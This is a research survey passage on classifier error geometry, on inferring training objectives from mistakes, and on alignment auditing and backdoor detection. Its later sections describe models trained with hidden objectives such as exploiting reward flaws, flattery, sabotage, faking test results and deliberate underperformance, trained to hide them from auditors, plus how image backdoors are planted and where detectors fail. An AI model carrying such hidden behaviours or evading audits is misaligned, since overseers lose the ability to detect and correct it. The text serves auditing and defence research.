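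Other measures of position also add little to confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026) used distances between an image's internal features and those typical of its class. In a ten-class image classifier, these distances had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for confidence, and combining the two did worse than confidence alone. On ImageNet, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) used a more careful measure of how unusual an image's features are for its predicted class. Over 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images, it raised the average AUROC from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for one network and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for a network whose confidence was less informative.

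An older study, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020), compared input margins more directly, using DeepFool on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, with both ordinary and adversarial training. The paper shows the difference only in graphs, so there is no AUROC to compare with the others. Also, crossing the boundary nearest to a misclassified image may lead to another wrong label.

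Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified training images. That can't be the full explanation, because test images, which don't contribute to the training loss, showed the same difference. Mickisch and colleagues also found that the boundary moved closer to the images after the first pass through the data. Lyu and Li found that it moved further away, but they kept training for thousands of passes after the network had fitted its data.

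Attacks can reverse the usual pattern. Kalita and Singh altered each pixel value by up to 2/255 to increase the loss as much as possible. Confidence then had an AUROC of 0.37 for telling original images from altered ones, so the altered images usually had the higher confidence. With changes of up to 8/255, altered images had the higher confidence about 98% of the time. The attack pushes the image past the boundary and well into the wrong region, where the score gap is large.

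Ordinary noise had a similar but weaker effect. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the AUROC of the score gap fell to 0.753. Checking whether the label stayed the same after blurring worked better, at 0.878, probably because blurring removes some of the noise. Small score gaps are therefore a good sign of errors only when the inputs resemble the training data.

None of these studies compares curvature at wrong and right answers. Paiton and colleagues' code is public, so running it on misclassified images would be a natural next step. The comparison should pair wrong and right answers with similar input margins, because distance from the boundary limits curvature. Spectral bias also predicts which way the boundary should bend near errors. If a network has blurred away the outer rim of a region, the learned boundary should bend away from the errors in that rim. The boundary tends to bend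 away from right answers too, so the effect would have to be stronger for errors.

### Wrong labels and rare classes

Some apparent errors come from wrong labels in the test set. Estimates for ImageNet depend on what counts as a wrong label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews one study that estimated that about 20% of the validation images are mislabeled and another that found that about 15% have several valid labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) checked 625 of the 1,000 classes and found that roughly 40% of images had several valid labels and about 5% had none. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) shows that ImageNet's label errors carry over into test sets derived from it.

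As networks improve, wrong labels make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and the network disagrees with all of them. If it also errs on 15% of the correctly labelled images, about a quarter of its apparent errors are labelling mistakes. If it errs on only 5% of them, about half are. Collecting images that networks fail on also raises the share of wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studies test images selected this way and reports, based on human checking, that 41% of the labels were wrong.

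Wrong labels affect margins differently in test and training data. A mislabelled test image can lie deep inside the region of its true class, so it counts as a confident error with a large input margin. Wrong training labels tend to make margins smaller. *The Missing Margin* (2023) found small input margins in networks trained on partly wrong labels, mainly because images with different labels then lie close together and the boundary has to pass between them. Researchers who find small margins at errors should therefore check the labels before attributing those margins to the shape of the true boundary.

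Kalita and Singh traced another kind of error in the retinal scans to rare classes. Drusen, small deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images but 25% of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them survived mild changes as often as its other answers did.

Kalita and Singh corrected many of these errors without retraining. To each class's score, they added the logarithm of the ratio between its share of the test data and its share of the training data. This raises the drusen score by 1.14 and lowers the score for a normal retina by 0.64, which shifts the boundary between them by 1.78. Averaged over the networks they tested, recognition of drusen rose from 14% to 53%. Many of the errors therefore came from a misplaced boundary rather than an especially irregular one.

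Removing 98% of the training images for two CIFAR-10 classes reproduced the effect. Recognition of those classes fell from 77% to 9%, but their label stability fell only from 87% to 82%.

Errors can also cluster in a few classes because those classes look alike. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* misclassified 16.3% of cats and 10.4% of dogs but 2.9% of cars. Comparing all wrong answers with all right ones mixes such errors with those due to wrong labels and rare classes. A fairer test of geometric difficulty would use images with checked labels and compare wrong and right answers within the same class.

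### Boundaries inside a prompt

A language model can also act as a classifier through in-context learning. It predicts the label of a new case from labelled examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. If each case is a pair of numbers, the model's answers can be plotted on a plane, as with the wavy curve.

*Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) did this with six models of 1.3 to 13 billion weights, far weaker than current ones. Even when a straight line separated the two classes and the prompt contained 128 examples, every model's map was broken into fragments with jagged edges. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, but a model could be highly accurate and still have a fragmented map. Wrong answers in such a map can lie far from the true line but close to a learned boundary, like the false islands described earlier.

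The maps don't show whether wrong answers have small score gaps. The model could give the two labels similar probabilities within a fragment, so that small changes in the prompt would flip its answers, or it could strongly favor one label there. Comparing the two labels' probabilities at wrong and right points would distinguish these cases, and would allow language models to be compared with image classifiers by AUROC.

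Distance and curvature are harder to define for text. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) tries to extend the usual definition of a boundary, a tie between the highest-scoring labels, to language models. But a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, so one can't change it gradually until two labels tie. One alternative is to measure the boundary in the space of the model's internal vectors. The final layer computes scores as weighted sums, so the boundaries between labels are flat in the space of its input vectors. Any fragmentation in the plane must come from how the earlier layers turn numbers in the prompt into vectors.

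## Can errors reveal the objective a network was trained on?

Blurring, shortcuts, scarce data and rare classes each produce somewhat different errors. An auditor has to work backwards from a network's mistakes to the target rule or training objective that best explains them. But an error is a disagreement with a target rule, so the auditor can't list the mistakes without first assuming one. In practice, the auditor has to compare candidate rules or objectives by how probable the network's answers would be if each were the true one.

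### Networks with different objectives often fail alike

An error helps identify a network's training objective only if it is more probable under one candidate objective than under another. Many errors don't help, because networks with similar biases tend to misclassify the same inputs. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 image networks trained on labels with eight self-supervised ones, which learn their features from unlabelled pictures. It tested whether pairs of networks err on the same silhouettes, outlines and pictures with misleading textures more often than expected by chance. Errors overlapped as much between the two kinds of network as within each kind.

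The objectives differed less than this suggests. A self-supervised network can't name objects until it gets a final layer trained on labels, so the comparison is between two ways of learning features, not two target rules. One self-supervised method, SimCLR, also coped much better than the others with some kinds of noise. Geirhos and colleagues could not say whether this came from its objective or from the way it altered the training pictures.

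A network's errors partly reflect how it was trained. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measured how often exactly one of two networks classifies a test image correctly. This happened more often as their training methods diverged, from different starting weights alone to different datasets.

Language models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question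 chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. An error caused by an attractive wrong option is mostly evidence about the question.

Shared errors may be better evidence of a common origin. One pair of models in Kim and colleagues' data gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, and one of the two was built on a model closely related to the other. Another pair, from two different companies, did so on 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Attractive wrong options alone can't easily explain such close agreement.

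### Ten inputs that matter

Suppose two candidate rules, A and B, give different labels to 2% of inputs. On those inputs, a network trained on A follows A 90% of the time, and a network trained on B follows A 20% of the time. An auditor tests ten of them and the network follows A on nine. If the inputs are independent, the odds in favour of A change by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9^9\times 0.1}{0.2^9\times 0.8}\approx 95{,}000.$$

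Each match multiplies the odds by 4.5, and each mismatch divides them by 8. Eight matches would still favour A by about 2,600 to 1, but six would leave the odds at only 2 to 1.

Finding ten inputs where the rules disagree takes about 500 random tests, and counting only the total errors in those tests would discard most of the evidence. Suppose the network also errs on 5% of the inputs where the rules agree. Measured against rule A, a network trained on A would make about 25 errors in 500 tests, and one trained on B about 32. These counts vary by about 5 by chance, so the totals barely distinguish the two rules. The 25 or so errors on inputs where the rules agree are equally likely under both, so they don't help identify which rule the network was trained on.

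An auditor who knows the candidates can construct inputs on which they disagree. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) started from random noise and changed it step by step until, for example, one network confidently classified it as a 7 and another as a 3. At least one of the two must then be wrong, whatever the correct label is. The unknown system was human vision, and the candidates were nine networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers showed 30 people 720 of these images. The network that best matched the human answers had learned what each digit looks like, and it did better than networks that had only learned to tell digits apart. None of the nine fully explained the human answers. Some images looked like no digit to people, which counted against both candidates, so the method can also show that none of the candidates is right.

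In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) came closer to identifying a training objective. Their six candidate networks shared one architecture but had learned different tasks or used different data. In simulations, one network judged how different two faces look, and the researchers tried to identify the network from its judgments. They did so more reliably with face pairs chosen to make the candidates disagree than with random pairs, especially when the judgments were noisy.

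The researchers then collected similarity judgments from 90 people. Random pairs of faces didn't show clearly which network best matched those judgments, and neither did pairs that covered a wide range of differences. On pairs chosen to make the networks disagree, the clear best match was the network trained to infer the settings a graphics program had used to draw each face. That network had an advantage because the same program drew the test faces. The experiment supports choosing inputs on which networks disagree, but because it used similarity judgments, it doesn't show that errors alone would have been enough to distinguish the networks.

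### Why the odds are usually lower

The figure of 95,000 depends on the ten inputs being independent. If they are near copies of one another, as ten rewordings of one question could be, the network in effect makes a single decision about all of them, and the odds move by a factor of only 4.5.

Auditors often use language models to judge whether an answer fits a rule. These judges can also make correlated errors, so a larger panel isn't always better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11.

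Variation between training runs is a less obvious problem. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, on the same task 100 times. The resulting models had similar test scores but differed widely on other kinds of sentences. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that some runs alternate between competing grammatical rules during training, while accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences stays steady. The result of an audit of such a network would depend on when training stopped.

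In the example, if one in ten networks trained on B behaves exactly like a network trained on A, nine matches out of ten favour A by only about 10 to 1. Testing more inputs can't raise those odds, because the unusual B network would behave like an A network on those inputs too. The auditor would need more networks trained in the same way, but usually has just one.

The learned rule may also be one that the trainer never intended. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained networks to judge sequences of brackets, using examples that fit two rules. One accepts a sequence if every bracket closes properly, and the other if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The sequence "())(" satisfies only the second rule, because it has two of each bracket but they don't close properly. A network has learned the first rule if it rejects all such sequences, and the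 second if it accepts them all.

As with Shah and colleagues' digits stacked on photographs, these answers show what the network learned but not which rule the trainer had in mind. If two trainers intended different rules but used the same examples and procedure, no examination of the resulting networks could reveal which rule each had intended.

### One secret rule recovered and one not

Casper's 2023 challenge included a second network besides the transformer. It gave images of handwritten digits the label 0 or 1, and the task was again to find the secret rule. The rule used each image's distance from one picture of a 1, calculated by adding up the differences in brightness over all pixels. Images at a small or large distance had label 1, and those at a medium distance had label 0.

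Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered this rule without using any errors, since they had the images but not the correct labels to check the network's answers against. Casper had published the reference picture as a hint. When they plotted the activity of the network's last hidden layer, the images lay along two arms of a V, with label 0 around the corner of the V. The reference picture was at the far end of one arm, and its negative, with light and dark exchanged, matched the direction of the other arm.

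They then tried formulas until one fitted. The best one multiplied each pixel's brightness by the brightness of the reference picture minus one half, and added the results. This looks different from Casper's rule but is nearly the same. If x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and every pixel c of the reference picture is pure black or white, then

$$\sum_i |x_i-c_i|=\sum_i c_i-2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i-\tfrac12\right).$$

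The first sum on the right is a constant, so a cutoff on one measure is also a cutoff on the other. Only the grey pixels of the reference picture make a difference.

The recovered formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. That figure alone couldn't prove the formula correct, because the network erred on 4.4% of test images, and a rival rule that differed from the secret one on 2% of images might have matched about as well. Tests inside the network supported the formula, and Casper confirmed the solution. Casper also reports that one person found the rule using only the hint and the network's answers. Well-chosen inputs can therefore be enough to find a rule when the auditor has a strong clue about what to test.

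For the transformer, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could feasibly read the secret rule off the weights, because the network had stored shapes rather than formulas. Even a perfect table of labels would not reveal the whole program. One step adds 5.5 to totals below −3 in part of the grid. Those totals are whole numbers from −7 to −4, and only whether the result is negative affects the label. Adding 5.1 or 5.9 instead would also raise −4 and −5 above zero and leave −6 and −7 below it, so all 12,769 labels would stay the same.

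Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk." If networks generally interpolate between examples, as the transformer seems to, Casper argued, researchers shouldn't expect to find neat algorithms inside them, and even an excellent account of a network may teach us little about the subject it was trained on. This troubled Heimersheim and Hobbhahn less, because they didn't expect the secret rule to improve their predictions of what the network does.

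Their answer is enough to predict the network's outputs, but it doesn't tell an auditor what the network's makers trained it to do. Casper's general claim is harder to judge, because the evidence comes from two toy networks and one of them did learn a compact version of its rule. The image network may have done so because its rule needs only a weighted sum and two cutoffs, which a small network computes easily. The transformer received its numbers as arbitrary tokens and had no direct way to square them or take their roots.

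### Errors predicted from next-word training

The main training objective of large language models is public, so researchers can start from the objective and predict the errors. The models learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this objective should affect accuracy even on tasks that have nothing to do with predicting text. They expected models to be more accurate when the task is common, when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. If a task has a fixed procedure and one right answer, none of these factors should matter to a model that follows the procedure.

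They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models, on eleven tasks. GPT-4's results fitted the predictions.

| Task | Favourable case | Accuracy | Unfavourable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | probable sentence as answer | 51% | improbable word sequence | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | probable sentence as answer | 97% | improbable word sequence | 53% |
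| Translate into Pig Latin | most common variant | 42% | rare variant | 23% |
| Encode in a simple cipher | probable sentence as input | 21% | improbable word sequence | 11% |

The content of a wrong answer can be more revealing than the error rate. One cipher shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. With a shift of 13, which is common online, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer in internet text, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who miscounted letters would produce gibberish, but GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence with a similar opening, as one would expect from a system trained to continue text plausibly.

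This is good evidence that training shaped the errors, but weaker evidence about the training objective. A model trained on the same text with a different objective would also be trained on far more shifts of 13 than shifts of 12. McCoy and colleagues distinguish the training task from the training data and the architecture, and they set aside the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. To infer next-word prediction from the errors, an auditor would need to compare it with another objective on the same data, in a case where the two would be expected to produce different mistakes.

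Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived errors from training mathematically. They treated the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a high enough probability. Apart from correction terms, they proved that

$$\text{rate of false outputs}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate at telling valid statements from false ones}.$$

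For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on the share of them that appears only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after this training. The reasoning uses Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items seen once approximates the probability that the next item is new. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the true frequencies on average, which the usual loss encourages. These errors are not inevitable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes none of them.

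Grading explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked score answers only as right or wrong. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while one with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.5.

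In principle, an auditor could use the same formula in reverse, measuring how confident a model must be before it answers and inferring the penalty for mistakes during training. A cutoff near zero would suggest grading that rewards guessing, and a cutoff near 90% would suggest a heavy penalty for mistakes. This would work only if training had pushed the model close to the best strategy and the auditor could measure its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues cite data on GPT-4 that make the second condition doubtful, since the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards.

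### Reconstructing a reward

Developers often train a language model further with a reward, a score that is high for the answers they want. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to reconstruct the reward from the model's behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied it to language models trained to avoid toxic text, and found that the reconstructed rewards agreed closely with human judgments. But many rewards explain the same behaviour. Doubling every score, for example, doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore estimates a probability distribution over rewards, and treats a wide distribution as a sign that the behaviour isn't enough to identify the reward.

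In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the choice by focusing on hard cases. They trained small language models with a known toxicity score as the reward, then paired each model's answers from before and after that training. A reconstructed reward should score the later answer higher. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the reconstruction ranks wrongly or almost equally. The "failures" in the title are errors in the auditor's reconstruction, not errors by the language model.

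The results are mixed. In one comparison, the method raised the AUROC for separating preferred from rejected answers from 0.885 to 0.922, but the reconstruction's distance from the true reward also rose, from 0.709 to 0.822. The distance fell, to 0.628, only when the method used true toxicity labels to find the hard cases, and an auditor looking for a hidden reward wouldn't have those labels. Patel and colleagues say their method recovers the reward more faithfully, but this is true only of the versions that use the labels.

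They also proved that stricter demands on the hard cases leave fewer possible rewards. This helps only if the true reward is still among them, and the larger distance suggests that the method can move away from it. The reconstructed reward was still useful for training. A new model trained with it produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard reconstruction and 4% for the true reward.

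### Audits of hidden objectives

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden objective and another tries to find that objective. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for reading its internal activity. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The training-data search and the internal tools were key to success. The agent may succeed less often on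 other models, because the developers also used this game to improve it.

Mistakes can give evidence about a model's objective, as they did in one of the agent's investigations. Internal tools suggested that the model recommends bottled water too often, so the agent asked it for advice on a trip to Switzerland. The model suggested packing bottled water, which is poor advice there, and few ordinary objectives would produce it. But the agent found this mistake only because it already had a hypothesis to test.

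Sheshadri and colleagues broadened the comparison to 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe it, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses, only one of which had to be right.

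| Tool added to ordinary chat | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings that the target must continue | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

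The training method mattered as much as the tool. Having the model continue raw text worked in over 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. On the models trained on conversations and then given the more effective training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The best tools seem to work largely by getting a model to reproduce something like its training text, which bypasses its errors.

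In the "contextual optimism" case, which resembles the likelihood example, models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, because the agent had no reason to claim that it worked there. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the invented users mentioned Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented messages suggested a hypothesis, and the comparison tested it in cases where the planted behaviour would differ from normal behaviour. Finding the right hypothesis is even harder when a planted behaviour has a rare trigger.

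Audits do better when the model doesn't hide anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a person working with an auditing agent could assess five models. The pair identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so this is weak evidence about models that have been.

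Error patterns contributed little to any of these audits, even when the hidden behaviour consisted of errors. Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The internal tools pointed to programming contests, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by Taylor and colleagues of models that deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors could not identify those models from their answers alone.

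None of the 13 sets of tools in *AuditBench* collected a model's mistakes on questions with known answers and looked for a pattern, so the benchmark doesn't show whether that would help. A natural test case is agreeing with users who are wrong, a behaviour the auditor identified through ordinary chat in only 17 of 64 attempts. The auditor could ask each question twice, once plainly and once with the user suggesting a wrong answer. Mistakes that appear only after the suggestion would point to the hidden behaviour, since gaps in the model's knowledge would cause mistakes in both versions.

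## Can boundary shape expose a planted behaviour?

The bottled-water advice appeared in an ordinary conversation, but a planted behaviour with a trigger may cause almost no mistakes until someone supplies the trigger. A list of ordinary errors therefore gives little evidence of it, so detectors examine the learned boundary and the output margins instead.

### A backdoor that ordinary tests miss

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern trained into a network that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is present. In the classic version, an attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and changes their labels to one target class. The network learns to predict that class whenever an image contains the patch.

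Wang, Yao and colleagues planted such backdoors in four image classifiers, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image.

| Task | Accuracy, clean network | Accuracy, backdoored network | Triggered images sent to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Traffic signs | 96.8% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 98.1% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| Faces, 65 people | 98.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% |

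The backdoored network misclassifies nearly every image with the square, but an ordinary test set contains no such images. On about 12,600 traffic signs, the clean network made about 400 errors and the backdoored one about 440. Someone who has only the backdoored network can't know that a clean one would make about 400.

The wrong answers might still fall in the target class more often than in others. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried checking for this, as others had suggested, but the check consistently failed to expose the traffic-sign backdoor.

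The trigger opens a short path from almost any image into the target class's region. Ordinary images also have small input margins, so a short path alone isn't suspicious. The trigger is unusual because the same change works on nearly all images, whereas each image usually needs its own change to cross a boundary.

### The smallest change that works on every image

Neural Cleanse searches for that shared change. It needs the network's weights and a set of correctly labelled images. For each class t, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which says how far the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is

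$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta,$$

so a pixel stays as it was where m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m is 1. Gradient descent then minimises

$$\text{loss}(x',t)+\lambda\sum m$$

over all the images together. The first term rewards sending them to class t, and the second keeps the mask small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the change works on more than 99% of images.

This gives one mask size per class, and the last step is to check whether any is abnormally small. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 86, 90, 95 and 101. The median is 82, and the median distance from it is 8. Multiplying that distance by a standard correction factor of 1.4826 gives 11.9. The smallest mask is 70 below the median, so its anomaly index is 70 / 11.9, or 5.9. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and has an index above 2.

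In the original tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all six matching clean networks had an index below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In the network that recognises 1,283 faces, it flagged the right class and 23 others.

The change the search recovers may differ from the attacker's trigger. For the digits, it was a square in the same place as the trigger, with a mask size of 12 instead of 16. In a network that another group had backdoored by a different method, the real trigger had a size of 3,481, and the search found a change of size 311 in another part of the image. Both changes strongly activated the same internal units. The search result is therefore evidence that a class is easy to reach, but it may not show what the attacker planned to use.

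Wang, Yao and colleagues also found where the method stops working:

- Large triggers: on the traffic signs, a square wider than 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image, needed a mask as large as those of the normal classes.
- Several target classes: once more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs were targets, small masks were no longer unusual enough to flag. Each target still had a smaller mask than any normal class, so it was the outlier rule that failed and not the search.
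- Triggers that work on only some classes: no single change then affects all images, so the search has to treat each pair of classes separately.

### The class with the largest possible margin

A trigger doesn't have to be a patch. It can be a faint pattern over the whole picture or a slight warping, and a search built around masks may miss both. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid guessing the trigger's form by looking at the output margin. For each class c, with scores g, they compute

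$$r_c=\max_x\Bigl[g_c(x)-\max_{k\ne c}g_k(x)\Bigr],$$

where x can be any possible image, including meaningless noise. The search starts from 30 random images, follows the gradient uphill from each and keeps the largest result. It needs the weights but no real images.

The target class should have an unusually large maximum because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned example, whereas birds, say, vary in species, pose and lighting. The network can therefore overfit to the trigger. A linear classifier shows one reason for the extra margin. Suppose its score for class c is w_c·x and training gives every example an output margin of at least τ. Take an image x from class s and a poisoned copy x + v with the label t. Then

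$$(w_s-w_t)\cdot x\ge\tau,\qquad (w_t-w_s)\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau,$$

and adding the two gives

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v\ge 2\tau.$$

The trigger v has to cancel the image's margin for its own class and then create an equal margin for the target class. This sets a minimum for the target class but no maximum for the others, so a normal class could also exceed 2τ.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues illustrate the effect with points in a plane. Each of three classes has 500 training points, drawn from many small clusters to imitate natural variety. They added either 10 or 100 poisoned points labelled as class 3 and trained a network with three hidden layers. Both versions reached nearly 91% accuracy on clean points, and the backdoor worked 92% of the time with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. In both, the largest margin for class 3 was much higher than those of the other classes, and the gap was clearer with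 100 poisoned points. A map of the labels alone would miss this evidence because it doesn't show how high the score rises behind the boundary.

To decide whether the largest value is an outlier, MM-BD sets it aside, fits a probability distribution to the others and calculates

$$p=1-H(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

K is the number of classes, and H(r) is the fitted probability that a normal class has a maximum below r. The method reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, H(r) = 0.99 gives p = 0.086, so no backdoor is reported, while H(r) = 0.999 gives p = 0.009, so one is. The arbitrary scale of raw output margins doesn't matter because the method compares classes within one network.

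On CIFAR-10, with 30 networks for each of ten attacks, MM-BD found the backdoor and named the right target class in 77% to 100% of networks, depending on the attack. It raised false alarms on 13% of clean networks, more than the intended 5%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to estimating the distribution from only nine normal values. Neural Cleanse raised false alarms on 43% of the same clean networks. It found most of the patch backdoors but only 37% of those that altered a single pixel in images from many classes.

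A stricter threshold of 0.005 reduced MM-BD's false alarms on CIFAR-10 to zero but lowered its detection rate from 91% to 82%. The main test used only 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks, so the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

Some of the method's assumptions are easy to break. If every class is a target, there are no normal values to compare against. A clean network can also have one dominant class, for example because its training set had far more examples of it. In classifiers for three-dimensional point clouds, MM-BD found 7 of 10 backdoors and raised 2 false alarms on 10 clean networks. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that such networks have natural patterns that act like triggers. They also found that an attacker who controls training and knows about the test can make the target class look normal, though this lowers accuracy somewhat and takes more computing time.

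### Maps of predicted labels

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the least information of the three, because it needs only the network's predicted labels, not its scores or weights.

The method picks three clean images and takes the plane that passes through them. It extends the plane beyond the images by a factor of 5 in each direction and records the network's label at each point of a 100 by 100 grid. It repeats this for 20 sets of three images. In a backdoored network, the regions around the three images tend to shrink, and the target class tends to fill much of the space around them.

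Two numbers summarise a map. One is the share of its area that has the labels of the three images. The other is a version of entropy,

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_m p_m^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=10,$$

where p_m is the share of the map with label m. With α = 10, the largest share dominates the sum. Ten equal shares give 2.3, while a map with one label on 80% of its area gives about 0.25. A low value on either measure counts as a sign of a backdoor.

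Most of the map lies far from any photograph. If the extension adds five times the original width on each side, the triangle between the three images covers at most 0.4% of the area. So Model X-ray mainly measures which label the network gives to inputs unlike its training data. That needn't reveal anything about the boundary near real images, but it can still be a useful sign of a planted behaviour.

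On each of four datasets, Su and colleagues trained 20 clean networks, plus 20 backdoored networks for each of seven attacks. The table shows the AUROC for telling backdoored networks from clean ones, averaged over the attacks.

| Images | Network | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | Model X-ray, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.768 | 0.863 | 0.892 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional | 0.890 | 0.743 | 0.978 |
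| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | convolutional | 0.874 | 0.703 | 0.980 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | vision transformer | 0.872 | 0.207 | 0.944 |

An AUROC of 0.207 means that MM-BD usually gave higher suspicion scores to the clean transformers than to the backdoored ones. The results for backdoor patches that work on a single source class are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Wang, Xiang and colleagues detected 90% of these backdoors on CIFAR-10, but Su and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.081 for MM-BD on ten networks with this kind of backdoor. The two groups used slightly different networks, so MM-BD's performance may depend heavily on details of architecture and training.

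When all ten classes were targets, Model X-ray's area measure had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.671 for MM-BD and 0.439 for Neural Cleanse, but its entropy measure fell to 0.423. Unusual triggers also caused problems for Model X-ray. A trigger that warps the image made the area around clean images grow instead of shrink, and one that blends a picture faintly into the whole image evaded the entropy measure.

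An AUROC also doesn't show which cutoff to use. The best cutoff for the area measure was 18% of the map on CIFAR-10, 13% on traffic signs and 4% on CIFAR-100, and Su and colleagues needed networks whose status they already knew to find these values. A person who downloads one unfamiliar network may have no such networks to calibrate the cutoff.

### How the older methods have fared since

The original tests of Neural Cleanse poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training images, more than a careful attacker would. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, repeated the comparison with the lowest share that still gave a working backdoor. They trained ten clean networks and ten backdoored networks for each attack, and ran each detector five times on every network. These are their results for CIFAR-10, where images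 from any class could set off the backdoor. The last column shows their improved version of MM-BD.

| Trigger | Poisoned share of training images | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | Improved MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 92% |
| Blended pattern | 5% | 82% | 98% | 100% |
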